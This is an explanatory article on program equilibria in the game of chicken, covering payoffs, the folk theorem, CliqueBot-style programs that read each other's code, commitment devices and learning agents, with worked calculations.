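# Program equilibria of the game of chicken between agents that read each other's source code

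## Chicken played by programs that read each other

In game theory, the game of chicken models a conflict between two players. It is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken". Each driver wants to keep going straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash, the worst outcome for both. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this game. Biologists call it hawk-dove and apply it to animals competing for food or territory.

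In the usual version, each player has to guess what the other will do. In what game theorists call a program game, the players hand the decision to computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing a move. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the idea to human institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. Reading the code does not always remove the guesswork, because the other program's move may depend on what it reads.

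### Payoffs and equilibria

Each player can either dare (hold course) or swerve (yield). If both dare, they crash. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column player swerves | Column player dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row player swerves | 0, 0 | -1, +1 |
| Row player dares | +1, -1 | -10, -10 |

Game theorists label these payoffs with four letters. T (temptation) is the payoff for daring against a player who swerves, here +1. R (reward) is each player's payoff when both swerve, here 0. S (the "sucker's payoff") is the payoff for swerving against a player who dares, here -1. P (punishment) is each player's payoff in a crash, here -10. Any symmetric two-move game with T > R > S > P is a game of chicken.

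Each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's move, since daring against a swerver scores 1 instead of 0, and swerving against a darer loses 1 point instead of 10. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Chicken therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, which are strategies without randomness. In one, the row player dares and the column player swerves, and in the other they swap roles. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they dare, and the payoffs give no reason to select one over the other. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by daring.

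There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Suppose the other player dares with probability p. Daring then has an expected payoff of -10p + (1 - p) = 1 - 11p, and swerving has an expected payoff of -p. The two are equal when p = 0.1. If both players dare with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy. They crash 1% of the time, both swerve 81% of the time, and one dares while the other swerves the remaining 18% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is -0.1, slightly worse than the 0 they would get if both always swerved.

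In general p = (T - R) / ((T - R) + (S - P)), which here is 1 / (1 + 9). If the payoff from a crash were -100 instead of -10, p would fall to 0.01 and the players would crash once in ten thousand games. Their expected payoff would rise to -0.01, so players who randomise this way do better when the crash is worse.

In the hawk-dove version, two animals contest a prize worth V, and each either fights (hawk) or gives way (dove). A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each on average. Two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so they average (V - C)/2 each. With V = 2 and C = 20, the payoffs are 2 for a hawk against a dove, 0 for the dove, 1 for each of two doves and -9 for each of two hawks. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves the best replies unchanged and gives the chicken table above. The probability of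 playing hawk in the mixed equilibrium is V/C, again 0.1.

All this depends on C being greater than V. If the prize outweighs the injury, (V - C)/2 is above zero, and fighting a hawk is better than giving way to one. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate (the counterpart of swerving) or defect (the counterpart of daring). Its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, with the last two swapped from their order in chicken. A player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting whatever the other does, so it doesn't need to predict the other's move, as a player in chicken does. Retaliation also hurts the retaliator more in chicken, because a player who dares against a darer loses 10 instead of 1, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma defecting is already the better reply to a defector.

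### The program game

Preston McAfee described programs that read each other in an unpublished 1984 paper, before the idea was called program equilibrium. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, arrived at it independently and credited McAfee in a late note. He built on a suggestion by Ken Binmore, who imagined players with their own programs, encoded as numbers, written on their foreheads. Howard's main example was a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If five of these and five programs that always defect all play one another once, each copy-recogniser scores 13 points on Howard's payoffs and each defector scores 9.

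Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, extended the setting from the prisoner's dilemma to two-player games in general. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved a "folk theorem" about the payoffs that such equilibria can sustain. The prisoner's dilemma has remained the standard example. Rubinstein left a game close to chicken, in which two drivers approach a narrow bridge, as an exercise for his readers.

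A program game of chicken runs as follows:

1. Two designers each write a program and submit it, without knowing which program the other will submit.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program as its input.
3. Both programs run, and each outputs a move, dare or swerve.
4. The payoff table turns the two moves into payoffs, which go to the designers.

If the programs are A and B, their moves are A(text of B) and B(text of A). Language models can now write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write Python programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and for a game about collecting coins. The models could revise their programs over ten rounds, after seeing the code their opponent had submitted in the previous round.

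The simplest programs ignore their input:

```
DareBot(their_code):
    ignore their_code
    output dare

SwerveBot(their_code):
    ignore their_code
    output swerve
```

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither designer would gain by submitting a different one while the other program stays the same. Two SwerveBots are not a program equilibrium, because either designer could switch to DareBot and get +1 instead of 0. DareBot and SwerveBot are one, because no program can get more than +1 against SwerveBot or more than -1 against DareBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that constant programs playing any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game form a program equilibrium. The same holds for the mixed equilibrium if programs may output probabilities, as Tennenholtz allows. Two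 programs that dare with probability 0.1 whatever they read are in equilibrium, since every program earns -0.1 on average against either of them.

The equilibrium is between the designers. The programs need not deliberate or reach an understanding with each other, and DareBot does neither. Critch and colleagues describe a base game, in which the programs make moves, and a higher-level game, in which the designers choose the programs. To test for equilibrium, one replaces one designer's program, runs both programs again and compares that designer's payoffs. The opposing program now reads a different text, so it may change its move. A designer can therefore treat only the other program's text as fixed, whereas a driver in ordinary chicken who considers daring instead of swerving can treat the other driver's move as fixed.

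For this reason, a program in equilibrium may output a move that is not the best reply to its opponent's move. Two of Howard's copy-recognisers cooperate with each other, although defecting against a cooperator pays more. Neither designer can get that higher payoff, because a program that defected would have a different text, and the opposing copy-recogniser would defect against it. Rubinstein therefore distinguishes rationality in choosing a move from rationality in choosing a machine.

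### How a program refers to its own code

Howard's program needs its own source code to compare it with the opponent's. A program that predicts its opponent also needs its own source code, because it has to work out what the opponent will do after reading that code.

The easy solution is for the rules to give each program its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language includes a term that stands for the program's own code. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, give every program its own text and the opponent's as inputs.

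A program can also recognise an exact copy of itself without this help. Howard wrote such a program in both English and BASIC. It consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes both checks. A program cannot quote its complete text, because, as Rubinstein notes, the whole is longer than any passage within it. Howard's program only has to quote its instructions, since these describe how the rest of the text should look.

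The recursion theorem of computability theory generalises this trick. For any procedure that takes a program's text as an input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text without being given that text. The economist Nakayama used the theorem to prove that a program can recognise similar programs as well as exact copies.

Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish a program's text from the strategy it defines, because many different texts can define the same strategy, and no general method can decide whether two texts do. Checking whether two texts are identical is easy, but it doesn't show how an unfamiliar program will play.

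### Programs that never stop

Howard saw that two programs can't both predict each other by running each other's code, although running a program is the natural way to find out what it will do. Each simulation would start another, so neither program would ever reach a move, and the payoff table has no entry for that outcome.

A program also cannot reliably tell in advance whether an opponent will run forever. Rubinstein argues this by contradiction. Suppose some program could always tell whether an opponent would stop when it reads that program's code. Someone could then write an opponent that runs this tester on the opponent's own code. If the tester predicts that the opponent will stop, the opponent runs forever, and otherwise it stops. The tester is therefore wrong about this opponent.

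So the rules of the game, or the designers, have to guarantee a move. There are several ways to do it:

- Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program stops. A designer who submits a faulty program gets a payoff worse than any in the table, and the other players get a better one.
- Howard sets a limit on running time or on the number of steps.
- Rubinstein adds a default action to the rules, which a player takes if the program produces no valid output.
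- Duclaux and colleagues admit only collections of programs in which every program stops against every other.
- Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined when programs do not stop, and look for best replies only among programs that do.

Designers can also build the safeguard into the program itself. The programs that Critch and colleagues study search for a proof about the opponent up to a fixed length and, if they find none, play a default move chosen beforehand. This default matters more in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs that default to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma get their designers P, which is better than S, but two that default to daring in chicken get their designers -10 each, the worst payoff in the game. Defaulting to swerving avoids the crash, but it gives an opponent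 a reason to be hard to predict.

### Programs that respond to what they read

With a default move, a program can use the opponent's code to choose what to play. In the pseudocode below, `predict` stands for any method of working out what the opponent will do after reading this program. It returns a move, or "unknown" if the method reaches its limits without an answer.

```
responder(their_code):
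    if predict(their_code) = dare:     output swerve
    if predict(their_code) = swerve:   output dare
    if predict(their_code) = unknown:  output default

matcher(their_code):
    if predict(their_code) = dare:     output dare
    if predict(their_code) = swerve:   output swerve
    if predict(their_code) = unknown:  output default
```

A responder plays the best reply to the move it predicts. It would be uninteresting in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply is always to defect. A matcher copies the predicted move. Howard described a matcher for the prisoner's dilemma, called TAT-FOR-TAT, which runs on a computer fast enough to finish forecasting a slower opponent's move before the time limit. Copying makes sense in that game because it rewards cooperation. In chicken, a matcher that meets a darer predicts the dare and copies it, causing a crash it could have avoided by swerving.

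`Predict` may be a simulation, a search for a proof, or a judgment from reading the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well language models make such judgments. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, removed the comments and revealing class names, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, which is now old, was right 88% of the time. A responder in chicken would need to be more accurate than that. If the opponent dares with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 - 11p for daring and -p for swerving, so the responder should dare only if it puts p below 10%.

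Constant programs are easy to predict. A responder swerves against DareBot for a payoff of -1 and dares against SwerveBot for +1, while a matcher gets -10 and 0 respectively. When two responders play each other, either one can dare while the other swerves, and both outcomes fit the definition equally well. The result therefore depends on how `predict` works and on the default moves their designers chose.

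## Which outcomes program equilibria can sustain

Two of Howard's copy-recognisers cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each would defect against any program with different source code. The same method can keep both programs swerving in chicken, which is not an equilibrium when drivers simply choose moves. It can also sustain much worse outcomes, including one in which the programs crash 10% of the time. The folk theorem for program equilibrium describes which outcomes can be sustained.

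### The folk theorem

The name "folk theorem" comes from the theory of repeated games, where many game theorists knew a similar result before anyone published it. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that each prefers to punishment, since they can punish a deviation in later rounds. Tennenholtz showed that programs can do this in a game they play only once, because a program can find the deviation in its opponent's code and punish it in the same round.

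The theorem sets two conditions on a pair of payoffs:

- The pair is feasible if the players can get it on average when each chooses a move at random, with fixed probabilities and independently of the other.
- The pair is individually rational if neither player gets less than their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player who replies as well as possible.

As Cooper and colleagues state the theorem, a program equilibrium can produce a pair of payoffs if and only if the pair is feasible and individually rational.

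To find the minimax payoff in chicken, suppose the column player dares with probability q. The row player then expects 1 - 11q from daring and -q from swerving. Both payoffs fall as q rises, so the column player minimizes the row player's best payoff by always daring. The row player's best reply is to swerve, for a payoff of -1. The game is symmetric, so the minimax payoff is -1 for both players.

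Swerving also guarantees at least -1 without any knowledge of the opponent, because a player who swerves gets either 0 or -1.

### Proving it with a program that compares code

The proof uses a copy-recogniser like Howard's. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call such a program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a "clique" of identical programs. A general version for chicken looks like this:

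```
CliqueBot(their_code, my_role):
    if their_code = my_code:
        if my_role = row:      dare with probability p
        if my_role = column:   dare with probability q
    otherwise:                 output dare
```

A program needs access to its player number so that two programs with identical source code can play different moves. Tennenholtz's language includes a term for this number.

Take any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least -1, and choose p and q to produce it. The proof that two CliqueBots are in equilibrium has three steps:

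1. If both designers submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the texts match. The programs dare with probabilities p and q, and the designers get the intended payoffs.
2. If one designer submits anything else, the other designer's CliqueBot finds a difference and dares. The new program gets -1 if it swerves and -10 if it dares, so it can't get more than -1.
3. The intended payoffs are at least -1 each, so neither designer gains by switching.

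Conversely, no equilibrium can give a designer less than -1, because that designer could switch to SwerveBot and get at least -1 against any opponent. The payoffs must also be feasible, since the two programs randomise independently.

For other games, Tennenholtz replaces daring with a strategy that holds the deviating player to their minimax payoff. With three or more players, the program also checks which player's program text differs, and the remaining programs all punish that player.

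### Why both programs can swerve

When p and q are both 0, CliqueBot swerves against a copy of itself and dares against everything else. The table shows what a designer gets by submitting various programs against it, assuming the responder and the matcher predict CliqueBot's move correctly.

| Program submitted | Its move | CliqueBot's move | Payoff to its designer | Payoff to CliqueBot's designer |
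|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identical CliqueBot | swerve | swerve | 0 | 0 |
| SwerveBot | swerve | dare | -1 | +1 |
| Responder | swerve | dare | -1 | +1 |
| DareBot | dare | dare | -10 | -10 |
| Matcher | dare | dare | -10 | -10 |

A program that dares against CliqueBot must have a different text, so CliqueBot dares too, and the program gets -10 instead of the +1 that a driver could get by daring against a swerver. The best a different program can do is swerve, which gets -1. Two CliqueBots get 0 each, so mutual swerving is now an equilibrium.

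The incentive to dare against a swerver is still there in the payoff table. CliqueBot acts on it when it meets SwerveBot.

### The full range of outcomes

If the row player dares with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is

-10pq + p(1 - q) - (1 - p)q = p - q - 10pq.

The column player's is q - p - 10pq. Programs can sustain any p and q for which both of these are at least -1. Some examples:

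| Row dares | Column dares | Crash rate | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | 0% | 0 | 0 | yes |
| always | never | 0% | +1 | -1 | yes |
| never | always | 0% | -1 | +1 | yes |
| 50% | never | 0% | +0.5 | -0.5 | yes |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | -0.1 | -0.1 | yes |
| 31.6% | 31.6% | 10% | -1 | -1 | yes |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | -2.5 | -2.5 | no |
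| always | always | 100% | -10 | -10 | no |

The outcomes in which one player always dares and the other always swerves are on the boundary, since the swerving player gets exactly -1. DareBot and SwerveBot produce these outcomes without CliqueBot. If the row player always dares, the column player's payoff is -1 - 9q, which is below -1 if there is any chance of a crash, so the column player must always swerve.

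No program equilibrium can make a crash certain, because either designer could replace their program with SwerveBot and get at least -1 instead of -10.

### Crashing one time in ten

In the strangest case in the table, both programs dare with probability 0.316. They crash 10% of the time, both swerve about 47% of the time, and exactly one dares in the remaining 43%. Wins and losses cancel out, so the crashes bring each designer's average payoff to -1, the same as from always yielding to DareBot.

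In ordinary chicken, neither player would keep this up, because always swerving against an opponent who dares 31.6% of the time yields -0.316, much better than -1. But if the opponent is a CliqueBot, a designer who switches to SwerveBot causes it to dare every time, so the designer still gets -1.

At exactly this point, the designers are indifferent between keeping CliqueBot and switching to SwerveBot. If the CliqueBots instead dare with probability 0.3, they crash 9% of the time and get -0.9 each, and a designer who switched to any other program would do strictly worse. Both designers would be better off if they switched together to the CliqueBot that always swerves against its copy, but a designer who switched alone would cause a certain crash because the two programs' texts would no longer match.

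No equilibrium has a crash rate above 10%. The players' payoffs sum to -20 in a crash and to zero in every other outcome. If they crash with probability c, their expected payoffs sum to -20c. Each player gets at least -1 in equilibrium, so the sum is at least -2 and c is at most 0.1.

To reach this maximum, both players must get exactly -1. Their payoffs differ by 2(p - q), so p and q must be equal, and 10p² = 1 gives p = 1/√10, or about 0.316. Tennenholtz points out that computers can store probabilities only to a limited precision. A designer would have to round p down, because rounding up would push the payoffs below -1.

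The maximum crash rate depends on the crash payoff. With a crash payoff of -100, the players' expected payoffs sum to -200c, where c is the crash rate, and c can be at most 1%. These maximums are 10 and 100 times the crash rates in the ordinary mixed equilibrium.

### Programs that randomise together

Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a version of the folk theorem for correlated play, in which the players' random moves can depend on each other. Instead of programs, it uses "commitment devices", a broader category that includes lawyers and published price guarantees. Each device sets its player's move based on the device the other player has chosen.

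In their construction, each player submits a plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. The plan assigns a probability to each pair of moves. If the plans match, the devices add the two random numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select a pair of moves from the plan. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback moves, which in chicken means daring.

Neither player can bias the selection, because the fractional part of the sum is uniformly random as long as one number is, whatever the other number is. A player can also choose a move without committing to it, and the other device cannot read that move in advance. In chicken the other device would then dare, so the player who declined to commit gets at most -1.

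Correlated play can greatly increase expected payoffs in some games. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, each gets 0. When each fights independently with probability f, each expects 10f - 8f², which is at most 3.125. With a correlated plan that selects one of them to fight, with equal probability, each can expect 5.

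In chicken with the payoffs used here, correlating the players' moves adds no new payoff pairs. Suppose a correlated plan has the row player alone dare with probability a, the column player alone dare with probability b, and both dare with probability c. The row player then gets a - b - 10c and the column player b - a - 10c. If the players instead act independently, with the row player daring with probability p and the column player with probability q, they get the same payoffs when p - q = a - b and pq = c.

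Such p and q always exist. Suppose a ≥ b, and let d = a - b. As q rises from 0 to 1 - d, with p = q + d, the product pq rises continuously from 0 to 1 - d. Since c is at most 1 - d, pq equals c for some q in this range.

This works because the payoffs from a win and a loss add up to the same total as the payoffs from two swerves (T + S = 2R). Correlation can still change how the players get their payoffs. For example, each could win half the time instead of both always swerving.

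A participant in a 2013 online discussion of programs playing chicken proposed a simple lottery of this kind. In that game, if one player dared and the other swerved, the darer got two cookies and the swerver got one. If both dared or both swerved, neither got anything, so the programs needed a way to select one player to dare.

In the proposal, each designer flips a coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, into an otherwise identical program. If the two digits differ, the first player's program dares and the second's swerves, and if they match, the second's dares and the first's swerves. Each program dares against any opponent that isn't one of these two versions.

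Another participant objected that two programs with the same digit would make the same move, and the proposer replied that the rules would have to let each program see which player it represented. These programs never crash, and with the payoffs used here their designers get 0 on average. A designer gains nothing by choosing the digit deliberately, because who dares still depends on the other designer's coin flip.

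### Programs that pay for computing time

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) allows any program, including ones that might run forever. To discourage long computations, he multiplies a player's payoff by δ, a number slightly less than 1, for every step the program takes. He suggests a δ of about 1 - 10⁻¹², at which a program that runs for a million steps loses about a millionth of its payoff. If a program never produces a move, it gets 0 and its opponent gets the highest payoff possible for the move the opponent made.

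These rules need payoffs that are never negative. Otherwise a player facing a loss could reduce it by computing for longer, or avoid it by never stopping. Adding 10 to every payoff solves this problem for chicken:

| | Column player swerves | Column player dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row player swerves | 10, 10 | 9, 11 |
| Row player dares | 11, 9 | 0, 0 |

The minimax payoff is now 9. Fortnow's programs compare code and combine random strings in much the same way as the devices of Kalai and colleagues. If the code doesn't match, his program simulates the opponent and chooses the reply that minimizes the opponent's payoff. In chicken, it could skip the simulation and dare, since daring lowers the opponent's payoff whether the opponent swerves or dares.

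Fortnow proves that programs can come as close as desired to any correlated outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff, if δ is close enough to 1. The proof assumes that both players can do better than their minimax payoff, as they can in chicken.

Discounting payoffs for computing time rules out the equilibrium with exactly 10% crashes. Each player would get 9 before the discount, but so would SwerveBot, which swerves immediately instead of first comparing two texts. Its payoff is therefore discounted less, and either designer would switch to it. With a crash rate of 9.9%, each player gets 9.01 before the discount. If δ is close enough to 1, the extra 0.01 outweighs the additional discount for comparing the texts.

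### Programs that differ by a space

CliqueBot only works if the designers submit exactly the same text. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gave two examples of differences that would make it fail. One designer might type an extra space, or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Changing a comment would also make it fail, even though comments don't affect how the program runs.

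Two mismatched CliqueBots both dare, so a mistake of this kind costs each designer 10 points in chicken.

Suppose a designer expects the opponent to submit a CliqueBot that swerves against copies, but thinks the text of their own CliqueBot would match it only with probability m. Submitting CliqueBot then has an expected payoff of -10(1 - m), whereas submitting SwerveBot always gives -1. CliqueBot is better only if m is above 0.9.

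Designers could make the comparison less strict, for example by removing spaces and comments from both texts first, but renaming a variable would still cause a mismatch. Looser tests are also easier to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early prisoner's dilemma tournament in which some programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thought the winning program had contained such words and defected anyway.

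LaVictoire and colleagues consider giving CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept. The designer would have to include only programs that accept this version in return. Two programs can't contain complete copies of each other, because each text would have to be longer than the other, so the list would need to describe some of its entries indirectly. The list would also cover only programs that the designer had thought of. Matchers that look for a proof of the opponent's move don't depend on how the opponent's source code is worded.

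### Many incompatible versions

Even perfect typists would have to agree on which CliqueBot to submit. There is a different version for every p and q that the folk theorem allows, and each can be written in countless ways. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". *Safe Pareto Improvements* puts the gap in the research plainly:

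 earlier work on program games studied their Nash equilibria, and left aside what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead lets players hold mistaken beliefs about which programs their opponents will submit.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the 2010 paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, acknowledges that its construction also needs "substantial coordination". It suggests a default plan, such as the one with the highest total payoff. That rule would not pick out a single outcome in chicken, where the total is zero for every outcome without a crash. Mutual swerving ties with the two outcomes in which one player wins, and each designer prefers the outcome in which their own program wins.

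The participant who proposed the coin-flipping programs in 2013 recognised that there were infinitely many such families. He argued that choosing one was still easier than the original game, because a message from one designer to the other would be enough to settle the choice.

Another proposal in the same discussion allows the programs' texts to differ. Each program computes a hash of each text, a number that changes unpredictably when the text changes. If the sum of the two hashes is odd, the program with the higher hash dares and the other swerves. If the sum is even, the program with the lower hash dares instead. Each designer adds a random comment to the code, which makes it random who dares. CliqueBot would fail if the comments differed.

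This rule forms an equilibrium in chicken without any punishment. If the hashes are unpredictable, a program that follows the rule dares half the time against any opponent. An opponent that always plays the best reply gets +1 half the time and -1 the other half, for an average of 0. An opponent that follows the same rule also averages 0.

But both designers still have to choose the same rule. The proposer gave the example of an opponent that uses the hashes to look up a digit of pi, which decides who dares. Two unrelated rules would agree only by chance, so the programs would crash 25% of the time and each designer would get -2.5 on average. That is better than the -10 from two mismatched CliqueBots, but worse than the -1 from always swerving.

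### The cost of punishing

CliqueBot's threat to dare is free if the opponent swerves, and even earns its designer a point. Against DareBot it causes a crash.

LaVictoire and colleagues call a program "unexploitable" if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. The version of CliqueBot that swerves only against copies of itself meets the equivalent standard in chicken, since it never swerves against an opponent that dares. Meeting this standard protects a designer from the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken it exposes the designer to the worst payoff, which results when both players dare.

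The punishment never happens in equilibrium, because both designers submit the same program. The punisher's own losses matter when a designer is unsure what the opponent will submit. Suppose the opponent submits DareBot with probability x and a matching CliqueBot otherwise. CliqueBot has an expected payoff of -10x and SwerveBot gets -1, so CliqueBot is better only if x is below 10%. Daring against a mismatched program only some of the time would reduce the punisher's expected losses, but a designer who expects DareBot does best to submit a program that swerves.

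## Equilibria in which one program always dares

DareBot is in equilibrium with SwerveBot, and also with any other program that swerves against it, since the payoffs are the same. Such programs include:

- a responder that predicts DareBot's move correctly
- a program that swerves against DareBot's exact text and dares against everything else
- a program that swerves if the opponent's text is shorter than 100 characters, as DareBot's is.

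These programs play differently against other opponents. For example, the first two dare against SwerveBot, while the third swerves. This doesn't affect the equilibrium, because DareBot's designer already gets the best possible payoff and so has no reason to switch programs.

### The winner dares against every program

The winning program has much less freedom. Suppose that two deterministic programs, W and L, are in equilibrium, and that W dares and L swerves. W's designer then gets +1 and L's gets -1.

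W must dare against every program that the rules allow. Suppose it swerved against one of them, X. If L's designer submitted X instead of L, X would get 0 by swerving or +1 by daring. Both are better than the -1 that L gets, so W and L would not be in equilibrium.

W behaves exactly like DareBot, although its code may be very different. For example, it could simulate the opponent for a million steps and then dare regardless of the result. Another example is the row player's CliqueBot from the folk theorem, in the version where the row player always dares and the column player always swerves. This program compares the two texts and dares whether or not they match.

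Many programs can beat a particular opponent but can't win in equilibrium. A responder gets +1 against SwerveBot, but SwerveBot's designer could switch to DareBot and get +1 instead of -1. The CliqueBot that swerves against copies of itself also gets +1 against SwerveBot, but SwerveBot's designer could submit a copy of that CliqueBot and get 0.

The condition can be easier to meet if the rules allow fewer programs. Duclaux and colleagues admit only a finite set, so a winner has to dare against only those programs. But that set always includes the constant programs, so a winner that doesn't randomise still has to dare against DareBot.

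### A commitment with an exception

A program that dares against DareBot loses 10 points, while one that swerves loses only 1. A designer might therefore want a program that dares unless the opponent is committed to daring.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, considers a similar rule in its 2026 research agenda. In its example, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each can verify what the other has done only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before learning that the demands are incompatible. To avoid this, each could commit to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment.

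The Center doubts that this would solve the problem. An AI might expect others to make high demands if they see that it will back down. It would then prefer to keep its unconditional commitment.

The same thing happens in chicken. Here is a version of the rule:

```
AlmostDareBot(their_code):
    if their_code dares against every program:   output swerve
    otherwise:                                   output dare
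```

No method can carry out this test on every possible text, but the program could at least recognise DareBot. The entries in the table hold if the program classifies these four opponents correctly and the responder predicts the program's move.

| Opponent | AlmostDareBot's move | Opponent's move | Payoff to AlmostDareBot's designer | Payoff to opponent's designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | dare | swerve | +1 | -1 |
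| Responder | dare | swerve | +1 | -1 |
| An identical AlmostDareBot | dare | dare | -10 | -10 |
| DareBot | swerve | dare | -1 | +1 |

AlmostDareBot beats SwerveBot and the responder but is in equilibrium with neither, because the losing designer could gain 2 points by switching to DareBot. AlmostDareBot is in equilibrium with DareBot, which beats it.

Two copies of AlmostDareBot both dare against each other and crash. Each would swerve against DareBot, so neither dares against every program, and the exception doesn't apply to either. If the exception instead covered any opponent that was going to dare in this game, AlmostDareBot would be a responder.

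Making the exception narrower doesn't restore the equilibrium. Suppose a program dares unless the opponent's text contains a particular 50-digit number. The losing designer could get a better payoff by including the number, so the program can't win in equilibrium. In practice, nobody is likely to guess the number, but the exception in AlmostDareBot is much easier to guess. A designer who suspects that the opponent would yield rather than crash only has to try DareBot.

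### An exception that works

A program that randomises can sometimes swerve against DareBot without making DareBot the better choice for the other designer. Suppose the program dares against everything except DareBot's exact text, against which it swerves 80% of the time. DareBot's designer then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-10) = -1.2, which is worse than the -1 they would get from a program that always swerves.

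This program is in equilibrium with SwerveBot, and it wins even though it doesn't always dare. If it meets DareBot, its designer expects a payoff of 0.8 × (-1) + 0.2 × (-10) = -2.8, instead of the -10 from a certain crash.

To find how far such exceptions can go, suppose that the winner swerves with probability s against a program that dares with probability x. That program's expected payoff is

x - (1 - s) - 10x(1 - s) = -1 - 9x + s(1 + 10x).

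The losing designer has no reason to submit it if this is at most -1, which requires s ≤ 9x / (1 + 10x). The winner can therefore swerve at most 82% of the time against a program that always dares, 75% of the time against one that dares half the time, and never against one that always swerves. The limit is highest against a program that always dares, so the winner can't be certain to swerve against any program.

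### Only the loser needs to read

In these equilibria, DareBot wins without reading its opponent's code. SwerveBot loses to DareBot without reading code either, but it also swerves against opponents it could have beaten. A program that swerves against DareBot but dares against SwerveBot has to read its opponent's code to tell the two apart.

Duclaux and colleagues also study games in which programs have only partial information. Each program receives a belief about the opponent's code instead of the code itself. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. If a program receives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, its move can't depend on the opponent's program, so its designer is effectively choosing a move in the ordinary game.

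Suppose that in chicken the row player's program gets no information about its opponent and the column player's program gets full information. If the column player submits a responder, the row player gets +1 by daring and -1 by swerving, so the player without information wins. The column player could instead win by submitting DareBot, which doesn't use the extra information, if the row player expected this and swerved.

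When a program reads its opponent's code, what it reads can influence its choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who has the source code of an AI that trades shares. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. Because the researcher releases the virus only when confident that the AI will pay, an AI that would refuse never receives the demand.

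Refusing works there because the researcher's decision depends on the AI's code, but it doesn't work against DareBot, which dares no matter what the other program would do.

Learning programs can discover the same tactic. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), two learners played chicken repeatedly and adjusted their strategies after each game. Each got 30 if both swerved and -30 if they crashed. If only one dared, it got 40 and the other got 0. A learner could choose its move with or without first predicting its opponent's, and it learned how often to predict.

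When both learners used a simple method that ignored the opponent's learning, one ended up always daring and the other always swerving. Small differences in their starting values determined which one dared. More sophisticated learners also considered how their own play would affect what the opponent learned. A setting controlled how large a learning step they expected the opponent to take.

In one match between sophisticated learners, the learner with a setting of 3 moved towards daring without predicting, and its opponent, with a setting of 1, learned to swerve. The paper compares the first learner's behaviour to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

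A higher setting was not always better. With a learning method called LOLA, learners set to 3 averaged 33 against learners set to 1 and about 39 against learners set to 10, but learners set to 10 got 0 against learners set to 1. When two LOLA learners had the same setting, the most common outcome at some intermediate values was that both swerved, so such learners could learn something other than daring unconditionally.

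### The paradox of omniscience

Brams described the advantage of daring against a predictor in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), long before the term "program equilibrium" existed. In his example, a person plays chicken against an omniscient being that can foresee the person's choice. The person dares, and the being foresees this and has to swerve to avoid a crash.

The paradox requires that the being is omniscient and that the person knows it. Suppose the person doesn't know, and dares 10% of the time as in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary chicken. The being foresees each choice and makes the opposite one. The person gets +1 in 10% of games and -1 in 90%, for an average of -0.8, while the being averages +0.8. If instead the person wrongly believes that an ordinary opponent is omniscient, the person dares and may crash.

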